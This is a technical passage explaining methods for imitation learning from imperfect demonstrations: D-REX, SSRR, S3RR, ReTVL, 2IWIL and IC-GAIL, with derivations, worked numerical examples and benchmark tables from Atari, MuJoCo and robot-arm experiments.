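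$$p_\epsilon=(1-\beta)(1-\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\frac{|A|-1}{|A|}.$$

The first term covers the clone's own mistakes and the second covers random ones. The slope with respect to $\epsilon$ is $\beta-1/|A|$, so noise adds mistakes only if the clone is right more often than a random choice. With four actions, going from no noise to full noise raises the mistake rate from 40% to 75% if $\beta=0.6$, but lowers it from 90% to 75% if $\beta=0.1$.

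The calculation treats $\beta$ as the same in every state and counts mistakes rather than lost return, so Brown and colleagues also measured directly how noise affected return. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, the clone's average return fell almost steadily as they added noise, until it reached the level of random play.

A clone can beat random behaviour overall and still be worse than random in one important state. Suppose the walker is on a 10-metre track with a kerb halfway along. The demonstrator had a habit of stopping at the kerb, so the clone walks 5 metres and then stands there until time runs out. On flat ground, a random action makes the walker fall half the time and otherwise does no harm. At the kerb, one random action in four carries it over, and the other three do nothing. If the walker has plenty of time, the average distances are:

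| Noise | Average distance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 metres |
| 2% | 9.5 metres |
| 10% | 7.6 metres |
| 50% | 2.8 metres |
| 100% | 1.0 metre |

A little noise nearly doubles the distance because it breaks the habit. D-REX would still rank the noiseless runs first. Those runs consist mostly of standing at the kerb, so the network would learn to reward standing there. In the robot experiments, Brown and colleagues discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. That rule would remove the two wrong comparisons in this example, but the noiseless runs would still outrank the very noisy ones, so the network would still learn to reward standing at the kerb.

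Something similar happened on Atari. In Breakout, the player has to launch a new ball after losing one, and a clone without noise sometimes never pressed the button, so the lowest Atari noise level was 0.02 rather than zero.

### D-REX's results

The table shows average true returns. The demonstrations came from partly trained PPO agents.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Behavioural cloning | GAIL |
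|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | 972.9 | −115.9 | 85.2 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 94.7 | 29.75 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 22,543.8 | 1,013.75 | 737.5 |
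| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 801.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 1,122.5 | 426.5 | 364.8 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks without human rankings. As with T-REX on Atari, each figure comes from the best of three training runs. Hopper's standard deviation was 1,574.2, so some attempts there scored far below the average. On Q\*bert, the agent used a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

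Brown and colleagues also trained agents on a bare survival bonus, without demonstrations. These agents beat the best demonstration on three games, scoring 5,583.5 on Beam Rider, 68.85 on Breakout and 17,073.75 on Q\*bert. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence for D-REX, because a player can survive in those games by doing nothing. The survival agents scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest.

Some D-REX agents also learned to stay inactive. Early versions of the reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents collected it by remaining at the start screen. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues added four recordings of inactivity per game and ranked them last. This is a small human judgment, and they acknowledge that it puts some knowledge of the task into the reward.

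### SSRR: how much worse, as well as which is worse

D-REX uses the noise levels only to put the runs in order. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this wastes information. Take three runs with increasing noise and fix the predicted returns of the first and last, $r_1$ and $r_3$. The part of the pairwise loss that depends on the middle run is

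$$-\log\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}-\log\frac{e^{r_2}}{e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}},$$

which is lowest at $r_2=(r_1+r_3)/2$. If the clean run has a predicted return of 10 and the fully random run 0, the loss pulls the middle run towards 5, whether its noise level is 1% or 50%.

The effect should be weaker than this in practice. The theorem lets the three returns vary independently, but the network computes each return by summing the rewards of the states in a run. A run with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean one, so the network can hardly give it half the return.

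To find out how performance really falls, Chen and colleagues added noise to fully trained agents on five Atari games and five robot tasks. The drop had different shapes on different tasks, but an S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers described it well:

$$\sigma(\eta)=\frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta-x_0))}+y_0.$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise level, $c$ sets the height of the curve, $k$ its steepness, $x_0$ the position of the drop and $y_0$ the vertical offset. The curve explained 99.6% of the variance on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. However, these results came from trained agents, and a demonstrator who stops at the kerb would not produce such a curve.

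Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), first trains a policy and a rough reward on the demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). AIRL is a relative of GAIL whose discriminator contains a reward function that can be used afterwards. SSRR then runs the policy at many noise levels, adds up the rough reward over each run and fits the S-curve to the totals. Finally it trains a new reward network $R_\theta$ to match the curve, by minimising

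$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\sigma(\eta_\tau)\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\eta_\tau$ is the noise level of run $\tau$. The final network therefore learns how large the gaps between runs should be. The sizes of those gaps come from the rough reward, so an error in its overall trend carries over, while the curve smooths out errors on single runs.

The rough reward is least reliable for behaviour that differs from AIRL's own policy, as noisy runs do. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained Noisy-AIRL, a version whose discriminator receives noisy behaviour during training. The table gives the correlation between learned and true reward, averaged over five trials, for each way of producing the noisy runs.

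| Noisy runs from | Loss | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Behavioural cloning | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The full method's correlation averages about 0.95. Chen and colleagues report an average of about 0.75 for earlier work, but that average uses a Hopper result for D-REX from runs made with AIRL. With D-REX's own behavioral cloning, the Hopper correlation is close to zero and the average is 0.48.

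On Hopper, the reward learned from cloned runs was useless under both losses, while the reward learned from AIRL's runs was fairly good under both. So the copy of the demonstrator has to work before degrading it is useful, and a better loss does not make up for a bad copy. Cloning from a handful of demonstrations is fragile. For example, D-REX's HalfCheetah clone had a return of −115.9, compared with the demonstrator's 187.7.

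Policies trained on SSRR's reward earned 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant. The demonstrations had averaged 1,085, 1,130 and 1,157, so the average gain was about 200%. D-REX's policies earned 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one. This treats the methods equally, but both would look worse on a task without a known reward.

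#### A table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also taught a Sawyer robot arm to hit a topspin stroke. They guided the arm by hand through five weak strokes, which were slow, had little spin and barely cleared the net. They could not use fully random joint speeds on a real arm, so they added smooth disturbances to the speed commands, from none at level 0 to eight at level 8.

The trained policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues report 40% more topspin. They measured spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by 14%. That acceleration includes gravity, which may explain why the two figures differ. The comparison used ten successful strokes, but the policy succeeded on only 75% of its attempts. It was much more reliable than plain AIRL, which succeeded on 20%, but less reliable than the demonstrations, which all cleared the net.

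### Other ways to spoil a policy

A later paper by Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), raises two objections to ranking runs by noise. One is that noise does harm only if it hits at an important moment. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, random actions during that time hardly matter, while the same number during a difficult manoeuvre could ruin the attempt. Two runs with equal noise can therefore differ greatly in quality.

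The other objection is that noise produces only a narrow range of failures. A simulated cheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, so adding noise never makes it run backwards, which would be a worse failure. The reward network therefore gets no examples of purposeful behaviour in the wrong direction.

S3RR, an alternative to SSRR, trains several AIRL policies and handicaps each one to a different degree. The handicap is fewer demonstrations (from ten down to one), smaller networks, or a heavier penalty on large network weights. The rest of the procedure matches SSRR. The best demonstration earned 1,246 on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant.

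| Method of spoiling | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah policy | Ant correlation | Ant policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| Noise (SSRR) | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The weight penalty gave by far the best HalfCheetah policy, but on Ant all three handicaps led to policies worse than the average demonstration, which had a return of 1,298. The comparison with noise is rough because the SSRR figures are taken from the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations. Using fewer demonstrations produced rewards that had a correlation of about 0.94 with returns on both tasks, but the resulting policies were poor. This is another case where a reward that predicts returns well fails once an agent optimises it.

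Handicaps don't guarantee the right order either. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL did well with a penalty of 1 or 100 but acted at random with a penalty of 10. S3RR would rank that random policy above the good one trained with a penalty of 100. It also must train a separate policy for every handicap level, whereas adding noise requires only one policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task. The user therefore has to find one that suits theirs, without a true reward to check it against.

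### When progress is not steady

Researchers also commonly assume that later moments within one attempt are better than earlier ones. Many recent value models for robots, which estimate how close the robot is to finishing, are trained to predict the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. Halfway through a successful attempt, the target is 0.5. If the person steering the robot fumbles a grasp and tries again, the target still rises during the fumble.

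The method in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, retry-supervised value learning (ReTVL), uses such fumbles as training data. People label whether each attempt succeeded and, where the operator corrected a mistake, when the correction began. They do not provide rankings. ReTVL assumes that the value falls before a correction begins and recovers afterward.

The program turns each mark into comparisons between nearby moments. Within 2.4 seconds on either side of the mark, the value should be lowest at the mark and rise with distance from it. The loss has the same pairwise form as T-REX's, but it compares the values of two moments instead of summed rewards. Pairs that reach further from the mark count for less, because it is less certain when the mistake started and when the robot had fully recovered. Away from the marks, the model still learns from elapsed time.

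ReTVL then returns to behavioural cloning, giving more weight to stretches of action during which the value rises and less to those during which it falls. The policy can then learn the recovery without the fumble. Unlike D-REX, ReTVL does not search for behaviour better than any in the recordings.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm, with 30 labelled attempts per task for the value model and another 80 or 200 attempts for the policy. RECAP is a comparison method whose value model learns from progress alone. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

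| Task | Plain cloning | Weighted by RECAP | Weighted by ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Use a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |

Twenty trials are too few to say much about any one task, but ReTVL's total of 64 successes in 80 trials, against 50 for RECAP and 33 for plain cloning, is harder to attribute to chance. On recordings kept out of training, ReTVL also gave less weight to actions that people had marked as bad, an average of 0.11 against 0.54 for RECAP.

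The comparisons themselves seem to matter. With them, the model gave the moments before a retry a higher average value than the retry itself in 74.0% of cases. When the researchers instead added artificial dips to the progress targets, that share fell to 48.6%.

Labelling took about 43 seconds per attempt. Three annotators who marked the same corrections differed by only 0.19 seconds on average on when each correction began. They differed by 0.51 seconds on when things had started to go wrong and by 0.66 seconds on when the robot had recovered, which is why the method has annotators mark only the start of the correction.

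The agreement partly reflects which events annotators mark. They leave out collisions, corrections that do not help, and long detours, such as picking up the wrong object and finishing the task later. Outside the marked corrections, ReTVL still trains on elapsed time, so ten seconds spent carrying the wrong object are labeled as progress in its training targets if the attempt eventually succeeds.

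## Confidence scores and the classifier in 2IWIL

Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) takes its weights from confidence scores, rather than from marked corrections as ReTVL does. A person scores a small part of the data, and a classifier predicts the missing scores. GAIL then trains on all the data, with each state-action pair weighted by its score.

### The mixture and the scores

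Wu and colleagues start from the mixture described earlier, with some state-action pairs from an optimal policy, called the expert here, and the rest from any number of weaker policies:

$$p(x)=\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}(x),$$

where $\alpha$, the expert's share of the data, is the class prior. The confidence score $r(x)$ is the probability that the expert produced the pair $x$.

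Only a few pairs have confidence scores. The scored and unscored pairs must both be random samples from the same mixture, and the theory assumes the scores are exactly right. 2IWIL estimates $\alpha$ by the average score, so the estimate would be too high if the labeller scored only the clearest successes.

Bayes' rule turns the scores into the distribution that the agent should copy:

$$p_{\text{opt}}(x)=\Pr(x\mid\text{expert})=\frac{\Pr(\text{expert}\mid x)\,\Pr(x)}{\Pr(\text{expert})}=\frac{r(x)\,p(x)}{\alpha}.$$

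The learner cannot sample from $p_{\text{opt}}$, but it has plenty of samples from $p$. Weighting each sample by $r(x)/\alpha$, a technique called importance weighting, turns any average over the data into an average over the expert's behaviour. The weight equals $p_{\text{opt}}(x)/p(x)$, which is how common the pair is with the expert relative to the data as a whole.

Suppose there are only two kinds of pair, A and B. The expert produces A 90% of the time, the other demonstrators produce it 30% of the time, and a third of the data comes from the expert.

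| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, $p_{\text{opt}}$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Others, $p_{\text{non}}$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| All data, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence score, $r$ | 0.6 | 0.067 |
| Weight, $r/\alpha$ | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Weighted data, $(r/\alpha)\,p$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In 300 pairs, the expert contributes 90 As and 10 Bs, and the others contribute 60 As and 140 Bs. The total is 150 of each, so an agent that copies the raw data does A half the time. The expert contributed 90 of the 150 As, which gives A a score of 0.6, and 10 of the 150 Bs, which gives B a score of 0.067. After weighting, the As count as 270 and the Bs as 30, which restores the expert's 9-to-1 ratio.

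The weights also keep the expert's occasional Bs. A simpler rule, such as discarding every pair with a score below 0.5, would leave only As. That would do harm if B were, say, the short step the walker sometimes needs to regain its balance.

A confidence score depends on the mix of demonstrators in the data, so it does not measure the quality of the action alone. If the expert supplied half the pairs instead of a third, the scores for A and B would rise to 0.75 and 0.125, though neither action would be any better. A pair that everyone produces equally often, such as standing still at the start, always has a score of $\alpha$.

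### Where the idea comes from

Using confidence scores instead of labelled bad examples comes from positive-confidence classification, which Ishida, Niu and Sugiyama (2017) introduced in *Binary Classification from Positive-Confidence Data*. In one of their examples, a company wants to predict who will buy from it and who from a rival. It has data only on its own customers, but it can ask them how strongly they preferred its product. Ishida and colleagues prove that these data are enough to train a classifier to separate the two groups, if each customer with confidence score $r$ also counts as a rival's customer with weight $(1-r)/r$.

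The A/B example shows why this works. The expert contributed 90 As and 10 Bs. The weight $(1-r)/r$ is $0.4/0.6\approx0.667$ for A and $0.933/0.067=14$ for B, so the expert's As count as 60 non-expert pairs and the Bs as 140. These counts match the 200 pairs that the others contributed, even though the calculation uses only the expert's pairs and their weights.

Weights as large as 14 are a problem. When $r$ is close to zero, $(1-r)/r$ is huge, and a few examples dominate the training. Ishida and colleagues therefore have to assume in their error bound that no score falls below some positive minimum. 2IWIL avoids this problem because its data come from the whole mixture, and its weight $r/\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, which is 3 in the example.

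### Training the classifier

With enough scored pairs, one could weight them and run GAIL immediately. But scoring takes labour, and weighting makes a small sample effectively smaller. By the usual rule of thumb, 500 pairs, half with weight 1.8 and half with weight 0.2, are equivalent to about 305 pairs drawn directly from the expert. Wu and colleagues therefore first train a classifier to predict scores for the unscored pairs, so that the second step can use all the pairs.

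The classifier is a function $g(x)$, large and positive for pairs that look like the expert's and negative for the others. A loss $\ell$ penalises mistakes. If someone had sorted the data into expert and non-expert pairs, training would minimise the ordinary classification risk,

$$R(g)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{opt}}}[\ell(g(x))]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{non}}}[\ell(-g(x))].$$

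Nobody has sorted them, but Bayes' rule gives both distributions in terms of $p$ and $r$. Substituting them makes $\alpha$ cancel:

$$R(g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(x)\,\ell(g(x))+(1-r(x))\,\ell(-g(x))\big].$$

A pair with a score of 0.6 thus counts as 0.6 of an expert example and 0.4 of a non-expert one. This simple weighting is correct here because the pairs come from the mixture of expert and non-expert examples. Ishida and colleagues warn that it gives the wrong classifier when all the data are positive.

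So far the formula uses only scored pairs. Multiplying out the second term leaves a plain $\ell(-g(x))$ with no $r$ in it, and the average of that quantity can come from unscored pairs too. Theorem 4.1 moves a share $\beta$ of it over to them:

$$R_{\text{SC}}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\big[r\,(\ell(g)-\ell(-g))+(1-\beta)\,\ell(-g)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{unscored}}\big[\beta\,\ell(-g)\big].$$

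Wu and colleagues call this semi-conf classification because only part of the data has confidence scores. The estimate has the same expected value for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but its variance depends on $\beta$.

Sakai, du Plessis and colleagues (2016) had used unlabelled data in a similar way in *Semi-Supervised Classification Based on Classification from Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Most earlier methods assumed that the data had a particular shape, for instance that each class forms a cluster, and could do worse than ordinary training when the assumption was false. Using unlabelled data only to estimate an average requires no such assumption.

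### How much the unscored pairs help

In all their experiments, Wu and colleagues set $\beta=n_u/(n_c+n_u)$, where $n_c$ is the number of scored pairs and $n_u$ the number of unscored ones. This gives every pair equal weight in the average of $\ell(-g)$. They scored a fifth of their data, so $\beta$ was 0.8. The average therefore used five times as many pairs as it would have with the scored pairs alone, which cuts its variance to a fifth. The term containing $r$ still uses only the scored pairs.

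This $\beta$ gives the lowest variance only if the two parts of the estimate are uncorrelated. Proposition 4.2 includes a correction for their covariance, but Wu and colleagues omit it because it is laborious to compute and they assume it is small. The correction is not small in the A/B example. With the logistic loss, a correct classifier and a fifth of the pairs scored, the best $\beta$ is about 0.40, which lowers the variance of the estimated risk by 80%, while a $\beta$ of 0.8 lowers it by only 3%. The example is extreme because it has only two kinds of pair, which makes the two parts of the estimate perfectly correlated. But the effect probably has the same sign in many other cases, since raising $g$ lowers one part and raises the other. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) studies the best combination for a wider family of such estimators,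 and finds that its advantage over Sakai and colleagues' combinations is larger when the labelled data are balanced between the classes.

A less variable risk estimate does not guarantee better predicted scores either. Suppose a labeller scores 20 of 100 pairs, which happen to be 12 As and 8 Bs, while the full hundred are evenly split. With $\beta=0$, a classifier that treats A and B separately returns the scores it was given, 0.6 for A and 0.067 for B. With $\beta=0.8$, the unscored pairs add an error. The risk is then lowest at 0.72 for A and 0.053 for B, because A is more common among the scored pairs than in the data as a whole.

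A real classifier has to generalise to states that nobody scored, and there the unscored pairs may be more useful. But Wu and colleagues' error bound suggests that scores are still the bottleneck. In Theorem 4.3, the term for the scored pairs has a factor of $3-\beta$, so even unlimited unscored data, with $\beta=1$, would shrink the bound by only a third compared with using none. The unscored pairs may well help more in the second step, as extra demonstrations.

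### Why the loss must give probabilities

2IWIL needs accurate probabilities from its classifier, whereas most uses of a classifier only require the correct class. The probabilities matter because a pair with a score of 0.95 should count for more than one with a score of 0.6.

The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, which support vector machines use, can discard differences between confidence scores. For a pair with score $r$, the expected loss is $1+g(1-2r)$ when the output $g$ is between $-1$ and $1$. The minimum is at $g=1$ whenever $r$ is above one half, so scores of 0.6 and 0.95 produce the same output.

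Wu and colleagues used the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Its expected value is lowest at $g=\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, and passing $g$ through a sigmoid returns exactly $r$. A score of 0.6 gives $g\approx0.41$, and a score of 0.95 gives $g\approx2.94$. Losses that allow the true probability to be recovered this way are called strictly proper composite losses, and *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) develops their general theory.

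The guarantee holds at the lowest possible risk, which a trained network only approximates. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) studied this gap in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the pairs it scores 0.6 are the expert's. They prove that predictions are close to calibrated, in a smoothed sense, whenever no simple adjustment of the outputs would lower the loss by much. They consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet this condition.

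The classifier must be calibrated, and it must also tell the expert's pairs from the others. A classifier that gives every pair in the example a score of 1/3 is perfectly calibrated, since a third of all pairs are the expert's. But all the weights are then 1, so the second step is ordinary GAIL on the raw mixture.

### Keeping the risk from going negative

In preliminary experiments, Wu and colleagues sometimes saw the estimated risk fall below zero while the classifier overfitted, although the true risk can't be negative because it is an average of non-negative losses.

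The problem comes from the coefficient of $\ell(-g)$ for a scored pair, which is $1-\beta-r$. With $\beta=0.8$, it is negative for every score above 0.2. For an A it is $-0.4$, so an output of $g=10$ contributes about $-4$ to the sum over the scored pairs, and a larger output lowers the sum further. The unscored pairs are supposed to prevent this, because high outputs on similar unscored pairs raise the estimate. But a flexible network can memorise which pairs have scores. It can then lower the estimate without limit by giving very high outputs to scored pairs above 0.2 and very low ones to all unscored pairs. Every unscored demonstration would then get a weight near zero, regardless of who produced it.

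The remedy comes from *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* by Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), who had the same problem when training classifiers from positive and unlabelled examples. They trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The training risk fell below zero while the error on new digits rose. When they kept the part of the estimate that caused this at or above zero, the network ended with a lower test risk than either the uncorrected version or ordinary training on 100 even and 50 odd digits.

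For 2IWIL, Wu and colleagues first collect everything that multiplies $\ell(-g)$ into one term,

$$\hat R^-(g)=\frac1{n_c}\sum_{\text{scored}}(1-\beta-r_i)\,\ell(-g(x_i))+\frac{\beta}{n_u}\sum_{\text{unscored}}\ell(-g(x_i)),$$

and then minimise

$$\frac1{n_c}\sum_{\text{scored}}r_i\,\ell(g(x_i))+\max\{0,\hat R^-(g)\}.$$

Once $\hat R^-$ reaches zero, pushing it lower gains nothing. When the term falls too low on a batch of data, Kiryo and colleagues' own algorithm also takes a step that raises it again. The correction makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but they prove that, in their setting, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on their non-negative estimator.

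### Running GAIL on the weighted data

The whole algorithm is short:

1. Estimate $\alpha$ by the average of the given scores.
2. Train the classifier and predict a score for every unscored pair.
3. Run GAIL on all the data, with each demonstrated pair weighted by $r/\alpha$ when the discriminator trains.

The only change to GAIL's objective is in the term for the demonstrations, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\frac{r(x)}{\alpha}\log(1-D_w(x))\Big].$$

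The classifier and the discriminator are separate networks. The classifier distinguishes the expert's pairs from those of the other demonstrators and stays fixed after step 2, while the discriminator distinguishes the agent's pairs from the weighted demonstrations and changes every round.

Suppose the agent currently does A and B equally often. On the raw data, plain GAIL would give both a reward of $\log2\approx0.69$, so the agent would not change its behaviour. With the weights, the reward is $\log(1+0.9/0.5)\approx1.03$ for A and $\log(1+0.1/0.5)\approx0.18$ for B. The agent shifts towards A until it does A 90% of the time.

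Wu and colleagues point out that $\alpha$ only normalises the weights. A wrong estimate of $\alpha$ scales them all by the same factor, and because only the ratios between scores matter, the policy that best matches the weighted data is still the expert's.

*Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting* (2026) notes that importance weights have little effect on very large models after the early stages of training, because such a model can fit every example whatever its weight. That paper deals with small models and plenty of data, but the HalfCheetah discriminator in 2IWIL has about 12,600 parameters and only 2,500 demonstrated pairs to learn from, so the importance weights may lose their effect there. If the discriminator memorised those pairs, it would classify a clumsy one as a demonstration as confidently as a good one. GAIL reduces this risk somewhat,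 since the agent's pairs are new in every round and the discriminator never trains to completion on a fixed data set.

### How classifier errors reach the policy

The second step uses the predicted scores without correcting them. Suppose the classifier predicts 0.4 for A instead of 0.6, but predicts the correct 0.067 for B. If we ignore the few pairs that have scores of their own, the weighted shares are proportional to $0.4\times0.5=0.2$ for A and $0.067\times0.5=0.033$ for B. Dividing by their sum gives 0.857 and 0.143. The agent is now trained to do B 14.3% of the time, while the expert does it 10% of the time.

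That is a small change for a large error, and the result is still far better than the even split in the raw data. An equally large error on B has a much bigger effect. If the classifier is right about A but predicts 0.267 for B instead of 0.067, the shares become 0.692 and 0.308, and the agent aims to do B three times as often as the expert. Because only ratios matter, lowering A's score by 0.2 cuts A's weight by a third, while raising B's by 0.2 quadruples B's weight. Accuracy therefore matters most for the pairs that should have almost no weight.

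In a real task, wrong weights can also describe behaviour that no policy can produce. They might be high for the walker's long strides but low for the short steps it needs to get up to speed. GAIL then learns the closest possible behaviour.

The second step doesn't reveal such errors, because the discriminator can't distinguish an agent that perfectly matches wrongly weighted data from a successful one. A simple check before that step is to compare the average predicted score with the average given score. In the example with A at 0.4, the predicted average would be 0.233 and the given average 0.333, which is a clear warning. The check would miss errors that cancel out in the average.

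The scores may also contain errors. The risk is linear in $r$, so random errors average out over enough scores, but a labeller who is consistently too generous or too strict passes that bias on to the classifier. Shinoda, Kaji and Sugiyama (2020), in *Binary Classification from Positive Data with Skewed Confidence*, found that such skew can harm positive-confidence classifiers. Their correction requires knowing in advance how often the classifier should misclassify positive examples.

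Wu and colleagues acknowledge that errors may accumulate over the two steps. Their other method, IC-GAIL, avoids predicting scores at all.

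## How IC-GAIL uses confidence scores without a classifier

2IWIL separates the expert's behaviour from the mixed data and copies it. IC-GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence) instead combines the agent's behaviour with that of the other demonstrators, and trains the agent until the combination looks like the mixed data.

In the earlier example of 300 pairs, the demonstrations contain 150 As and 150 Bs, of which the non-experts contributed 60 As and 140 Bs. IC-GAIL keeps those 200 pairs and has the agent supply the other 100. If the agent supplies 50 As and 50 Bs, the total is 110 As and 190 Bs, which the discriminator can distinguish from the demonstrations. The total matches the demonstrations only if the agent supplies 90 As and 10 Bs, as the expert did.

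### The objective

In the notation used so far, IC-GAIL builds the mixture

$$p'(x)=\alpha\,p_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}(x)$$

and plays the usual adversarial game between $p'$ and the demonstrations $p$:

$$\min_\theta\max_w\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log(1-D_w)]+\mathbb{E}_{p'}[\log D_w],$$

where each subscript names the distribution that the pairs come from.

Theorem 4.4 of Wu and colleagues shows that this game has the right solution. For a fixed agent, the best discriminator is $D(x)=p'(x)/(p(x)+p'(x))$. Substituting it back gives $-\log4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,p')$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The best agent therefore makes $p'$ equal to $p$. Subtracting one mixture from the other cancels the non-expert part that they share:

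$$p'(x)-p(x)=\alpha\,\big(p_\theta(x)-p_{\text{opt}}(x)\big).$$

The difference is zero everywhere only if $p_\theta=p_{\text{opt}}$.

Nobody has a separate sample of non-expert behaviour, so Theorem 4.5 obtains one from the confidence scores. Since $1-r(x)$ is the probability that a non-expert produced the pair, Bayes' rule gives $p_{\text{non}}(x)=(1-r(x))\,p(x)/(1-\alpha)$. The factor $1-\alpha$ in the mixture cancels the denominator, and the objective becomes

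$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log(1-D_w)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[\log D_w]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}[(1-r)\log D_w].$$

The first term needs only unscored demonstrations, the second uses the agent's own trajectories, and the third uses the scored pairs. In the example, $1-r$ is 0.4 for an A and 0.933 for a B, so weighting 150 of each by $1-r$ gives the non-experts' 60 A's and 140 B's.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed agent, the error from finite samples shrinks as all three samples grow. The agent can always collect more trajectories, and unscored demonstrations are fairly easy to get, so in practice the number of scored pairs limits how far this error can shrink.

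IC-GAIL, as Wu and colleagues put it, "forgoes learning a classifier" and trains end to end, with the discriminator and the policy learning together from the start. It predicts no scores, so prediction errors cannot reach the policy. But it also cannot extend the scores to unscored pairs, so the few scored pairs have to represent all the non-expert behaviour. Later papers sometimes confuse IC-GAIL with 2IWIL. Yuan and colleagues, for example, describe IC-GAIL as first training a classifier to estimate whether a demonstration came from an expert, which is what 2IWIL does.

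### A weaker training signal

Mixing the agent's behaviour with other people's makes it harder to detect. Suppose again that the agent does A and B equally often. Then $p'$ is 0.367 for A and 0.633 for B, compared with 0.5 for each in the data. With the ideal discriminator, the reward is 0.860 for A and 0.582 for B, whereas the same agent would receive 1.030 and 0.182 in 2IWIL. Both methods reward A more than B, but the gap is 0.278 in IC-GAIL and 0.847 in 2IWIL.

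The discriminator's task is also harder, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is only 0.009 between the two mixtures that IC-GAIL compares, versus 0.102 between the agent and the expert. Multiplying the reward by a constant would restore the gap between A and B, but it would magnify the discriminator's errors by the same factor.

The signal weakens further when expert data is rare. If the expert supplied 5% of the data instead of a third, IC-GAIL's rewards would be 0.725 for A and 0.679 for B, while 2IWIL's would stay the same. Wu and colleagues explain this with the reward formula, where the agent's behaviour has a weight of $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ relative to the non-experts'. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the reward approaches $\log2\approx0.693$ whatever the agent does.

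### The threshold and its price

To keep the agent from disappearing into the mixture, Wu and colleagues set a minimum share $\tau$ for it. The version that they actually run is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log(1-D_w)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[\log D_w]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{scored}}\Big[\frac{1-r}{1-\alpha}\log D_w\Big],\qquad\lambda=\max\{\tau,\alpha\}.$$

The IC-GAIL experiments used $\tau=0.7$ on every task, although the expert supplied only about a third of the data. The agent's pairs therefore make up 70% of the mixture instead of 33%, so they influence the discriminator far more.

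The change also moves the target. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is now biased but do not work out by how much. The size of the bias follows from setting the new mixture equal to the data:

$$\lambda\,p_\theta+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{non}}=\alpha\,p_{\text{opt}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{non}}.$$

Solving for the agent gives

$$p_\theta=\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\,p_{\text{opt}}+\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big)\,p_{\text{non}}.$$

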